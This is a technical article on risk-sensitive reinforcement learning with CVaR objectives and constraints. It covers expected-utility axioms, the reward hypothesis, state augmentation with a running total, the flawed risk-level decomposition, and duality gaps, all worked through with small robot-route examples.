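Some policy always maximises the CVaR of return or comes arbitrarily close to the best value, but there may be no policy that satisfies a bound on the CVaR of cost. Suppose that on every route the robot has a collision with a cost of 100 in at least 4% of episodes. The CVaR of cost at $\alpha=0.1$ is then at least 40, so no policy meets a budget of 25, and the designer learns that the robot, the task or the budget has to change. Under the CVaR objective, training would produce the least bad policy. The designer could still examine its tail and decide not to deploy it, but would need a standard of acceptable risk, such as a budget, to make that decision.

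To check whether a budget $d$ is feasible, one can ignore the reward, find the lowest CVaR of cost that any policy can reach, and compare it with $d$. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes the same check for a single constraint on an expected value, where it means solving one ordinary MDP. A designer may want a deterministic policy because random decisions are hard to explain and account for, but this expected-value check is then NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. Szepesvári shows this by turning any graph into a constrained MDP that has a feasible deterministic policy exactly when the graph has a cycle that visits every vertex once, and deciding whether such a cycle exists is known to be NP-hard. Feasibility is also NP-hard when there are many constraints with different discount factors.

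A learning algorithm gives weaker evidence of infeasibility. The Lagrange multiplier keeps rising if no policy is feasible, but it can also rise for a long time when a feasible policy exists and the agent has not yet found it.

### The axioms of expected utility

Decision theorists often judge a ranking of gambles by the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state them for distributions over an agent's histories:

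- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change their order.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking satisfies all four if and only if it orders options by the expected value of some utility function.

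The CVaR objective satisfies every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence. At $\alpha=0.5$, it ranks a sure 4 above a lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, because their CVaRs are 4 and 2. If each is mixed half-and-half with a sure 10, the CVaRs become 4 and 6, and the ranking reverses.

| Option | CVaR alone | CVaR after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 with chance 0.6, otherwise 0 | 2 | 6 |

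The lottery's worst half contains four outcomes of 0 for each outcome of 10, so its CVaR is 2 and the sure 4 ranks higher. The added 10s fill the better half of each mixed distribution, leaving the entire original option as the worst half. The CVaR is then the original mean, which is 4 for the sure option and 6 for the lottery. The lottery now ranks higher because adding good outcomes has made the ranking risk-neutral about the original options.

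This reversal also occurs because CVaR uses the best threshold in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for each option separately. For a fixed threshold $s$, the formula is the expected value of an ordinary utility function with a kink at $s$, so independence holds. With $s=4$, the sure 4 has the higher value in both comparisons, and with $s=10$, the lottery does.

Testing the constraint requires a full ranking of options. A natural one, which Bowling and colleagues use for constraints on expected values, places every option within the budget above every option outside it, and orders those within the budget by mean return. This ranking also violates independence. With a tail budget of 25 and $\alpha=0.1$, the loading bay ranks above the corridor, whose CVaR of cost is 100. Now suppose the robot makes the trip in only a quarter of episodes and otherwise stays in the depot, with no return and no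 cost. The corridor's CVaR of cost is then exactly 25, which is within the budget, and its mean return is 2.5, against 2.25 for the loading bay, so the corridor ranks higher.

Bowling and colleagues defend the independence axiom with an example. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. But a designer who cares about the total harm from a fleet of robots can reasonably reject the axiom, because whether one more risky trip is acceptable may depend on how safe the others are. The drawback of rejecting it is that a developer could bring a dangerous policy within the risk limit by adding easy episodes to the test, which would dilute the dangerous ones without making any trip safer.

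The hard constraint also violates continuity. Suppose route A returns 10 at no cost, route B returns 5 at no cost, and route C returns 0 and always has a cost of 100. A mixture of A and C stays within the budget if the robot takes C in at most 2.5% of episodes. Its mean return is then at least 9.75, so it beats B. With any larger share of C, the mixture breaks the budget and ranks below B. No mixture is exactly as good as B, as continuity would require. Harm itself seems unlikely to become intolerable so suddenly, but an outsider can check a sharp limit more easily than a gradual trade-off.

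### Can a reward express these preferences?

These violations matter for Richard Sutton's well-known reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning, which holds that one can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári argues that constraints are evidence against the hypothesis, and gives an example with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns a main reward of 1 but a second reward of −1, staying on the left earns nothing, and staying on the right earns 1 of each. Only the first step counts, and the expected second reward must be at least 0.

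If the agent starts on the left half the time, it can always move right. If it starts there 80% of the time, it must stay put with probability 0.75, and if it always starts there, it must never move. An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, so the best action on the left could not depend on how often episodes start there. Here, episodes that start on the right offset those that start on the left, just as idle days in the depot made the corridor acceptable.

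Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that when a task combines the expected totals of several rewards, a single Markovian reward can express it only if the task amounts to maximising a fixed weighted sum of those totals. A Markovian reward here is one that depends only on the current state and action. The result rules out maximising the worst of several totals and giving one total strict priority over another. It also rules out constraining an expected total, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy satisfies the constraint or when the maximised and constrained rewards rank all policies identically.

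These results depend on what "expressing a task" means. Skalse and Abate require the reward to put all policies in the right order. If it only had to make one desired policy optimal, a Markovian reward could do so for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. In the earlier example with options A, B and D, the designer could reward the agent for choosing B, but would already have to know that B was the right choice. Skalse and Abate add that agents in complex environments seldom find the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

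An economist can make a decision-maker risk-averse by replacing money with a concave function of money, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markovian reward cannot apply such a function to the return if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two such rewards rank all possible trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a shift and a positive scaling. The theorem does not cover CVaR, which depends on the whole distribution and is not the expected value of any utility function. But because CVaR violates independence and the expected value of any reward satisfies it, no reward can reproduce the CVaR ranking of all options, even if the reward depends on the entire history.

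A reward can still lead to the right policy if the agent's state contains more information. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and shows that, with suitable penalties, the problem is then equivalent to one with a CVaR constraint. For constraints on expected totals, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's actions follow the optimal policy if its state includes the multipliers and these keep changing while it acts.

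Bowling and colleagues answer Szepesvári differently. They prove that a Markovian reward can represent a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies the four axioms and a fifth, which governs how preferences change when an experience is added at the start of a history. A constrained goal can violate independence and continuity, so it does not count as a goal in their sense. This makes the hypothesis precise but excludes many things that engineers want. Their treatment of risk is less convincing. In an example where the agent maximises mean return minus a penalty on variance, they attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend a larger state. A larger state helps the agent find the best policy, but the variance penalty still violates independence, however large the state is.

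Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but draw the opposite lesson from it. They regard an animal's goals as conditions to satisfy, such as gathering food within a "survival budget", because temperature, acidity and other bodily variables have lethal limits. They think a theory that leaves out such goals does not describe living agents. Despite his objection, Szepesvári still recommends understanding the single-reward problem first, because algorithms that keep adjusting the weights on several rewards can reuse methods made for it.

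### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

There is another reason to use CVaR, which does not depend on these axioms. CVaR is also the worst mean that can result if the probabilities of outcomes are wrong by a limited factor. For cost,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{\xi}\;E[\xi C]\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\xi\le\frac1\alpha,\;\; E[\xi]=1 .$$

The weight $\xi$ multiplies the probability of each outcome. An imagined adversary can make any outcome up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely, but must make others less likely so that the probabilities still sum to one. In the example where a policy has a cost of 100 in a tenth of episodes and 0 otherwise, an adversary with $\alpha=0.2$ can make the bad outcome five times as likely. It then occurs half the time, so the mean cost is 50, which is the CVaR.

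*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this to sequential problems. The adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors it chooses, but the product of these factors along any trajectory must not exceed a budget $\eta$. The paper proves that the worst expected cost equals the CVaR at $\alpha=1/\eta$. With $\eta=10$, the adversary can triple the probability of a bad transition at two steps of a trajectory, since $3\times3=9$, but not at three. The paper contrasts this with nested risk measures, which are much more conservative because they correspond to an adversary that can make the worst allowed change at every step. The equivalence holds for any fixed policy, so it remains true even though the paper's method for finding the best policy fails.

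If a simulator may understate the probability of a bad trajectory by a factor of up to 20, then $\alpha=0.05$ is a sensible choice. Maximising the CVaR of return then gives a lower bound on the mean return despite such errors. Bounding the CVaR of cost keeps the mean cost within $d$, but gives no similar protection for the return. Neither form protects against events that the simulator leaves out, because their probability is zero in the simulator and remains zero when multiplied by any factor.

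### Setting the level and the budget

A designer also has to choose a risk measure and its confidence level, as international banking regulators did when they moved from VaR to expected shortfall (CVaR) after the financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) explains that VaR failed to capture tail risk and that the earlier rules had encouraged banks to take it on. The Committee chose a confidence level of 97.5%, or $\alpha=0.025$. For normally distributed losses, expected shortfall at this level is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, almost the same as the 2.33 for the older standard, VaR at 99%. For losses with heavier tails, expected shortfall at 97.5% is usually higher than VaR at 99%.

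Besides the level, the standard sets out how to calculate the measure. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks calculate expected shortfall every day, for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses its own model. The basic horizon is ten days, but it can be as long as 120 days for risks that take longer to unwind. Banks also have to calibrate the measure to the twelve months in which their current portfolio would have lost most, chosen from a record going back to at least 2007. For risks that they cannot model well, they use a stress scenario, or the maximum possible loss if the supervisor rejects that scenario.

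For a learning agent too, an $\alpha$ of 0.025 means little until the designer specifies how long an episode lasts and which conditions it samples. Measuring the tail only in difficult conditions, as banks do with their stress period, would prevent easy episodes from diluting it.

The Basel standard sets no fixed limit like $d$. The calculation produces a capital requirement, so a bank can take more risk if it holds more capital. This makes the rule more like a price on tail risk than a CVaR constraint, though it acts as a limit for a bank that cannot raise more capital.

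A robot has no capital to set aside, so its designer has to choose $d$ directly. It helps to start with a single kind of disaster, with cost $K$ and probability $q$, and no other costs. For a budget below $K$, the constraint then requires

$$q\le\frac{\alpha d}{K}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, $d=25$ and $K=100$, the robot may have a disaster in at most 2.5% of episodes. A limit of 2.5 on mean cost would have the same effect, because only the product $\alpha d$ matters here. The two constraints differ when there are also routine costs. A robot that exceeds a speed limit for 20 steps in every episode has a mean cost and a CVaR of 20, so it meets the tail budget of 25 but far exceeds a mean limit of 2.5. Those routine violations leave only 5 of its tail budget, so if a disaster raises the cost of an episode from 20 to 100, the robot may have one in only about 0.6% of episodes.

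## How is the CVaR of return maximised exactly?

A designer who knows all the probabilities and rewards of an MDP can maximise the mean return by using the Bellman equation to work backwards from the end of the episode. This fails for static CVaR, because whether an outcome belongs to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes depends on what happened earlier in the episode and on what happens in other episodes.

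A two-step example shows the problem. The first reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance. Either way, the agent then reaches the same state, where it can take a safe action that gives a reward of 4 or a gamble that gives 0 or 12 with equal chance. Let $\alpha=0.5$. Each policy below has four equally likely totals, and its CVaR is the average of the two lowest.

| Policy | Totals | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
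| Always safe | 4, 4, 14, 14 | 4 |
| Always gamble | 0, 10, 12, 22 | 5 |
| Gamble only after 10 | 4, 4, 10, 22 | 4 |
| Gamble only after 0 | 0, 12, 14, 14 | 6 |

If the agent looks only at the rest of the episode, the safe action has a CVaR of 4 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0. Working backwards with CVaR therefore leads to the worst policy in the table. The best policy gambles after a 0 and takes the safe action after a 10, which keeps the episodes that start with 10 out of the tail. The episodes that start with 0 then make up the entire worst half, so the CVaR is their mean return, which is 6. No policy that depends on the state alone can reach 6, because the state is the same after a 0 and after a 10. Such a policy can reach at most 5, even if it randomises, because CVaR is convex under mixing.

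### Keeping a running total

Bäuerle and Ott's solution begins with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which makes the problem a joint maximisation over policies and thresholds. The order of the two does not matter, so one can put the threshold first:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_s\Big\{s-\frac1\alpha\,\min_\pi E\big[(s-R)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $s$, the inner problem is to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below $s$. The shortfall depends on the total return, which the state does not record. Bäuerle and Ott therefore add a number $z$ to the state, equal to the reward so far minus the threshold. It starts at $-s$ and changes by $r$ whenever the agent receives a reward $r$. If the episode ends with $z$ below zero, the shortfall is $-z$. The pair of state and $z$ is an augmented state that contains everything the agent needs. Writing $x$ for the original state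 and $R$ for the return from $x$ onwards, the best achievable value is

$$v(x,z)=\max_\pi E\big[\min(0,\,z+R)\big],$$

and one can compute it by working backwards in the usual way. The best CVaR is then the highest value of $s+v(x_0,-s)/\alpha$ over all thresholds, where $x_0$ is the starting state.

In the two-step example, the safe action has value $\min(0,z+4)$ at the second step, and the gamble's value is the average of $\min(0,z)$ and $\min(0,z+12)$. The gamble is better when $z$ is below $-8$. With a threshold of 12, the agent has $z=-12$ after a first reward of 0 and gambles, so its expected shortfall is 6. After a first reward of 10, it has $z=-2$, takes the safe action and has no shortfall. The overall expected shortfall is 3, so the formula gives $12-2\times3=6$, the CVaR of the best policy.

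A local search over thresholds can miss the best one. In this example, the best value for a given threshold rises to 4 at $s=4$, stays there until $s=8$, rises again to 6 at $s=12$, and falls after $s=14$. A search that increases $s$ from a low value until the result stops improving would end with a value of 4. For any one policy the expression is concave in $s$, but the best policy changes with $s$, and the maximum of several concave functions need not be concave. Since the threshold is a single number, one can try many values instead.

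A deterministic policy on the augmented state is enough to maximise the CVaR. For a fixed threshold, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. With the best threshold, that policy attains the highest CVaR of any policy, including those that randomise or use the whole history. If the episode has a fixed length, the state must also include the time step.

With discounting, $z$ becomes $(z+r)/\gamma$ after a reward $r$. If $\gamma=0.5$, for example, a remaining gap of 2 becomes a gap of 4, because the next reward has half the weight and must be twice as large to close it. With this rescaling, the optimal policy in an infinite-horizon problem does not depend on the time step. *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015) extends the approach to infinite-horizon problems in which the costs have no upper limit, and applies it to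 the linear-quadratic problem, a standard test case in control theory.

If episodes have a fixed length and there are finitely many states and rewards, $z$ takes finitely many values for each threshold and the method is exact. With real-valued rewards or discounting, $z$ is effectively continuous, so many researchers considered the method impractical.

### A reward at every step

Muni and colleagues identify two further defects, which matter most when the horizon is infinite. One is that the augmented problem counts only the final shortfall, so the agent receives no reward before the episode ends. A robot that falls into a crater at step 3 gets no signal until then, and it never gets one if the episode doesn't end.

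The other defect is in the Bellman operator, the update that value iteration repeats until the values stop changing. Bäuerle and Ott's operator, written for rewards, is

$$[Tv](x,z)=\max_a\;\gamma\,E\Big[v\Big(x',\frac{r+z}{\gamma}\Big)\Big].$$

There is no reward term, so if $v$ is zero everywhere, it stays zero. Muni and colleagues prove that zero is the only fixed point among bounded functions. Each update shrinks any bounded starting guess by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so value iteration converges to zero instead of the correct value function, which is unbounded because the shortfall grows without limit as $z$ becomes more negative. Value iteration can converge to the correct function from a suitable starting point, but only within a narrow class of functions. Among other conditions, these functions must never decrease in $z$ and must equal $z$ plus a constant on the negative side.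 It is unclear how to keep a neural network or a Q-learning table within that class.

Their repair is to subtract the shortfall that already exists. The new value function is $\bar v(x,z)=v(x,z)-\min(0,z)$, and the reward at each step is the resulting change in the shortfall:

$$\tilde r=\min(0,\,z+r)-\min(0,z).$$

In the discounted sum of these rewards, all the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the initial shortfall minus the final one. The initial shortfall does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is unchanged. In one of their examples, with $\gamma=0.5$ and $z$ starting at 0, the environment's rewards are $+1$, $-3$, $+1$ and then 0 forever. The new rewards are 0, $-1$, $+1$ and then 0 forever. Their discounted sum is $-0.25$, which equals the discounted return and is therefore the correct value of $\min(0,R)$. In the original formulation, the agent would have received 0 at every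 step.

The new operator is Bäuerle and Ott's with $\tilde r$ added. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, $\bar v$ stays within $\pm r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The researchers prove that the new operator is a contraction on all bounded functions, meaning that each update multiplies the largest difference between any two of them by at most $\gamma$. Value iteration therefore converges to the correct solution from any bounded starting point. The researchers also show that values of $z$ outside $\pm r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ can be clipped to that range without changing the result, because beyond it the threshold is either certain or impossible to meet.

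A computer still has to replace the continuous $z$ with a grid. Muni and colleagues round $z$ down to the nearest grid point for a lower bound on the best CVaR, and up for an upper bound. The proof assumes that rewards are never positive, but one can subtract a constant from every reward without changing the best policy. With a grid spacing of $\Delta$, each bound is within

$$\frac{\gamma\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

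of the best CVaR. The policy from the lower-bound calculation also has a true CVaR at least as high as the calculation reports, which is a useful guarantee for a safety method.

This bound is weak for small tails because $\alpha$ is in the denominator. The main experiments use $\gamma=0.9$ and 5,000 grid points between about $-110$ and $110$, so $\Delta$ is about 0.044. The bound is then about 0.4 at $\alpha=1$, 8 at $\alpha=0.05$ and 40 at $\alpha=0.01$, in a problem where no return is below $-100$. The actual error may be much smaller. In a test with increasingly fine grids, the upper and lower estimates converged to the value from a grid with 10,000 points.

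In these experiments, a robot has to reach a goal on a grid of four by five cells, and its moves go astray a quarter of the time. Each move earns a reward of −1, or −10 in a crater. The researchers solved the problem with value iteration, using the known probabilities, and with Q-learning, which learns from experience. Q-learning needs little extra data for the augmented state because the reward alone determines how $z$ changes. After each move, the algorithm can therefore update its estimates for all 5,000 values of $z$, as if the episode had started from each possible threshold. It provably converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

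Both methods gave similar policies in ten runs each. As $\alpha$ fell, the robot entered craters less often and the lower tail of its returns improved. For small $\alpha$, both methods' policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. The two methods differed slightly for $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches from a corridor along the bottom to a longer, safer route. These results confirm the theory in a very small world. Muni and colleagues did not test neural networks, though they argue that a network could take the continuous $z$ directly as an input.

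A single run gives the best policy for every tail fraction $\alpha$. The inner problem depends on the threshold but not on $\alpha$, so the table of actions stays the same and only the starting value of $z$ has to change.

### Tracking a risk level instead

Before this repair, many researchers looked for another extra variable because the running total is unbounded. In the most influential proposal, from the paper that links CVaR to errors in the model, Chow and colleagues track the current tail fraction, or risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1.

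Their method builds on a decomposition that Pflug and Pichler had proved. Suppose the next state is $x$ with probability $p(x)$. For a fixed policy,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{\xi}\sum_x p(x)\,\xi(x)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(x)}(R\mid x),$$

where the weights $\xi(x)$ lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and average to 1. The imagined adversary decides how to spread the worst $\alpha$ of episodes over the next states. If it gives $x$ a weight of 2, episodes through $x$ are twice as common in the tail as overall, and the risk level in $x$ doubles. In the two-step example with $\alpha=0.5$, the worst half under the best policy consists of all the episodes with a first reward of 0. They have a weight of 2 and a risk level of 1, so their CVaR is simply their mean, 6.

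Chow and colleagues turned this identity into a Bellman equation by letting the agent choose the best action for each state and risk level. They proposed computing values at a limited number of risk levels and interpolating between them. They also published proofs that the result approaches the optimum as the levels become denser. One calculation would cover all values of $\alpha$.

In their main experiment, a vehicle crosses a grid with 3,312 states and 80 obstacles. They trained policies on an accurate map and tested them 400 times on maps in which each obstacle had an even chance of having moved by one cell. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times, while the policy for $\alpha=0.11$ failed 5 times. On successful runs, its average cost was only about 4% higher. The method therefore found a far more robust policy, but they did not check whether any other policy had a better CVaR.

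In general, another policy can achieve a higher CVaR than the one the Bellman equation gives. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the published optimality proofs are wrong. In the true problem, $\max_\pi\min_\xi$, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the worst episodes by choosing the weights $\xi$. In the Bellman equation, $\min_\xi\max_a$, the adversary chooses the weights first and the agent can adapt its action to them. Moving second never hurts the agent, so the equation can overstate the best CVaR but never understate it. Chow and colleagues' proof swaps the min and max in its induction step, but the swap is valid only if both orders give the same value.

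Hau and colleagues give a counterexample with a single decision and $\alpha=0.5$. An episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always yields a return of 10. In state 1, a safe action yields 0, and a risky one yields $-50$ with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The next table gives the average return over the tail for different shares of the tail coming from state 1.

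| Share of tail in state 1 | Safe action | Risky action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The true CVaR of each action is the lowest value in its column, which is 0 for the safe action and $-14$ for the risky one, so the best possible CVaR is 0. The Bellman equation instead finds the lowest value in the last column, 4, which no policy achieves. The equation lets the agent switch to the risky action, which does well on average, when the adversary moves more of the tail into state 1, and switch to the safe action when the adversary moves it back. A real agent has to choose one action for state 1, and that choice determines which episodes are its worst.

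In this case the estimate is too high, but the mistake can also lead to a bad policy. Hau and colleagues' other example has three actions in state 1. At $\alpha=0.5$, the method predicts a CVaR of 100 and selects one of two actions whose true CVaR is 0. The third action has a CVaR of 50, but the method doesn't select it at any risk level. By changing the rewards and probabilities, they show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and can occur for any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. Using more risk levels does not help, because the error is in the equation, not the interpolation.

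The false result had stood for eight years, and several later papers had built on it, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues credit Yinlam Chow, the false result's first author, with comments that inspired their paper. The running-total method is unaffected because it involves only two maximisations, over thresholds and over policies. Hau and colleagues also prove that a risk-level method works for VaR for the same reason, since VaR is a maximum over ways of splitting the tail, whereas CVaR is a minimum.

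### What survives of the risk-level method

Pflug and Pichler's decomposition itself is correct, because the policy is fixed and there is no maximum over the agent's choices to misplace. Hau and colleagues give a short proof in which the adversary groups the outcomes by next state and first decides how much of the tail goes to each group. Its remaining choices in one group do not affect the others, and the worst mean within each group is a CVaR at the group's new risk level.

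This holds for a policy whose actions do not depend on the hypothetical risk level. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, Godbout and Durand (2025) study policies whose actions do depend on it, which are the kind that the method produces. They prove that the calculated value is then only an upper bound on the policy's true CVaR. It is exact if and only if one can assign a risk level to every point of every possible episode such that three conditions hold:

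- The risk levels match the weights that the truly worst episodes have.
- At each step, the weights on the next states average to 1.
- At each assigned risk level, the policy takes the action that it actually took in the episode.

Hau and colleagues' three-action example violates these conditions at $\alpha=0.5$. In state 1, the method's policy takes action 1 if the risk level is above 0.5 and action 2 otherwise. The risk level stays at 0.5 when the policy runs, so the policy takes action 2. The worst half of episodes is then all those that pass through state 1, which requires a risk level of 1 there. But at that level the policy would have taken action 1. No assignment satisfies all three conditions, which is why the predicted value is 100 but the actual value is 0.

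Godbout and Durand use the same example to show that a single policy on states and risk levels cannot always be optimal for every starting $\alpha$. The best choice in state 1 is action 2 for $\alpha=0.25$, action 3 for $\alpha=0.5$ and action 1 for $\alpha=0.75$. In all three cases the agent arrives in state 1 with a risk level of 0.5, so a single policy would have to take three different actions in the same situation. No algorithm can avoid this problem, so the method loses its main advantage. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each target $\alpha$, and leave open whether a risk-level policy with an accurate value always exists for a given $\alpha$.

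They also describe the running-total approach as limited to one $\alpha$ at a time, but while the threshold depends on $\alpha$, the table of actions that Muni and colleagues compute does not. Two agents that reach the same state with the same $z$ face the same remaining problem, so the same action is best for both even if their values of $\alpha$ differ. The risk level lacks this property, but it is easier to put on a grid because it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the range of $z$ depends on the rewards.

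### Choosing by a learned return distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning algorithms learn the whole distribution of the remaining return for each state and action, instead of only its mean. Researchers have built several risk-sensitive agents on these learned distributions, including one for robotic grasping. Choosing the action whose distribution has the highest CVaR is a natural way to make such an agent cautious. However, according to Muni and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that the resulting policy is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

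In the two-step example, the rule fails to maximise static CVaR even when the distributions are learned perfectly. The agent compares a CVaR of 4 for the safe action with 0 for the gamble, so it always plays safe and gets a static CVaR of 4 instead of 6. This happens because the rule considers the worst half of the episodes that continue from each state, and so applies a new threshold in every state, while static CVaR has one threshold for all episodes.

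A different choice shows that the agent does not maximise nested CVaR either. Suppose it can take a sure 3 or two coin flips in a row, each paying 0 or 8, again with $\alpha=0.5$. The total of the two flips is 0, 8 or 16 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so its CVaR is 4 and the agent chooses the flips. Nested CVaR applies the measure at each flip separately. Each flip is then worth 0, so the sure 3 is better. The agent's rule therefore differs from nested CVaR whenever luck can average out over later steps, and from static CVaR when earlier rewards matter.

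An agent that learns return distributions can still maximise CVaR, but it needs the running total in its state and must compare actions by their expected shortfall below the one threshold it started with. At $z=-12$ in the two-step example, the learned distributions then give an expected shortfall of 8 for the safe action and 6 for the gamble, so the agent correctly gambles. In 2025, Ávila Pires and colleagues developed this combination into a form of distributional dynamic programming that covers a broad class of objectives, including static risk measures. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz published another distributional Bellman equation for static risk in 2026, but Muni and colleagues point out that it has the same sparse rewards as the 2011 method. Kim and Min's 2026 version of Q-learning predicts the tail's value and its probability separately, and works only for finite horizons. Policy-gradient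 methods avoid Bellman equations for CVaR, but most of them search only among policies on the original state, and even the best of those policies in the two-step example has a CVaR of 5.

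## How is a bound on the CVaR of cost solved exactly?

The running total from the previous section also works when CVaR is in the constraint, but each threshold then gives a constrained MDP instead of an ordinary one. The best policy may have to randomise, and using a Lagrange multiplier can give a return that no safe policy achieves.

### Turning the tail budget into a limit on a mean

As Chow and colleagues proved, a policy meets the tail budget exactly when $s+\frac1\alpha E[(C-s)^+]\le d$ for some threshold $s$, and if any threshold works, the policy's VaR does. One can therefore optimise over the policy and the threshold together. Rearranging the inequality gives

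$$E\big[(C-s)^+\big]\le\alpha\,(d-s).$$

For a fixed threshold $s$, the CVaR bound is a limit on the mean excess of an episode's cost over $s$. The running total $z$ in the augmented state now starts at $s$ and falls by $c$ whenever the agent incurs a cost $c$. Chow and colleagues count the amount by which $z$ is below zero at the end of the episode. Another option is to count each unit of cost as it occurs, once $z$ has reached zero. Either way, the result is a CMDP on the augmented state. For example, suppose a robot has a tail budget of 25 speeding steps at $\alpha=0.1$, and $s=20$. The first 20 speeding steps in each episode then don't count, and the robot may average at most half a speeding step per episode beyond them.

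The last step is to find the best threshold. Only thresholds between 0 and $d$ can help, because the inequality cannot hold for a threshold above $d$ and, since costs are never negative, a threshold below 0 makes it stricter than $s=0$ does. If costs are whole numbers, so is the VaR, and a budget of 25 leaves only 26 thresholds to try. For each one, the best policy can be found by a linear program whose variables are the frequencies of augmented states and actions. The best of the 26 solutions is the exact optimum.

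An exact solution is practical only for small problems, because 1,000 positions, 1,000 time steps and 26 possible values of $z$ already give 26 million augmented states. A badly chosen threshold can only lower the return, because any policy that satisfies the inequality still meets the tail budget.

### Why the best policy may need a coin toss

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes at the start of each episode. Route X gives a return of 8 and a cost of 10, and route Y gives a return of 5 and no cost. Let $\alpha=0.1$ and let the cost budget be $d=5$. If the agent takes X with probability $p$, the CVaR of cost is $100p$ for $p$ up to 0.1, so the agent can take X in at most 5% of episodes. The best mean return is therefore $5+3\times0.05=5.15$. An agent that cannot randomise must always take Y, which gives a return of 5.

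With longer episodes, the agent never needs to randomise between more than two deterministic policies. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023) prove a general version of this for problems with non-negative costs in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, where the "cemetery" is the state in which an episode ends. Under mild conditions, a problem with $J$ constraints on expected totals has an optimal solution that mixes at most $J+1$ deterministic policies. This is because the achievable visit frequencies form a convex set whose corners are deterministic policies, and without a constraint some corner is optimal. A linear constraint cuts through the set and creates new corners on the edges between two old ones. Once the threshold is fixed, the tail budget is one such constraint, so two policies on the augmented state are enough. The agent can pick one of them at random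 at the start of the episode and follow it throughout. The CVaR objective adds no such constraint, so a deterministic policy is always enough there.

Chow and colleagues state that the constrained problem has a deterministic optimal policy that depends on the running cost, citing Bäuerle and Ott. Bäuerle and Ott's result is about minimising CVaR, and the example of routes X and Y shows that it does not hold when CVaR is constrained instead. A deterministic agent can get close to the optimum if the environment supplies the randomness, for example by taking X only after a rare, irrelevant sensor reading.

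### How a duality gap appears

Now suppose a designer tries to solve the same problem with a Lagrange multiplier, and the threshold adapts to whichever policy the agent considers. The penalised score is then

$$5+3p-\lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)-5\big).$$

Always taking Y scores $5+5\lambda$ and always taking X scores $8-5\lambda$. No mixture beats the better of the two, because mixing adds risk. At $\lambda=0.3$ both score 6.5, and any other multiplier raises one of them above 6.5, so the dual value is 6.5. The true optimum is 5.15. At this multiplier, the agent is indifferent between always taking X, which has twice the permitted CVaR, and always taking Y, which uses none of the budget. It would never choose the optimal policy, which scores only 5.15.

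The gap arises because the best return jumps as the budget $d$ increases. The best return is $5+0.03d$ for budgets below 10 and 8 at $d=10$, where the agent can take X every time. The dual method replaces this function with the straight line from 5 at $d=0$ to 8 at $d=10$, which gives 6.5 at $d=5$.

Fixing the threshold at 0 closes the gap. The excess is then the cost itself, and the score becomes $5+3p-\lambda(100p-5)$, which is linear in $p$. At $\lambda=0.03$ it equals 5.15 for every $p$, so the dual value is correct. The agent is still indifferent between all mixtures, as with an ordinary limit on mean cost, and must use the constraint itself to choose 5%. The dual value is exact if one fixes the threshold before introducing the multiplier, but it can be wrong if the threshold changes with the policy.

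The remaining difficulty is finding the right threshold. Suppose there is also a route Z with a return of 6 and a cost of 4. The next table gives the best policy for each whole-number threshold.

| Threshold | Limit on mean excess | Best policy | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | X in 5% of episodes, otherwise Y | 5.15 |
| 1 | 0.4 | X in 4.4% or Z in 13.3%, otherwise Y | 5.13 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Z in 15%, otherwise Y | 5.15 |
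| 3 | 0.2 | Z in 20%, otherwise Y | 5.20 |
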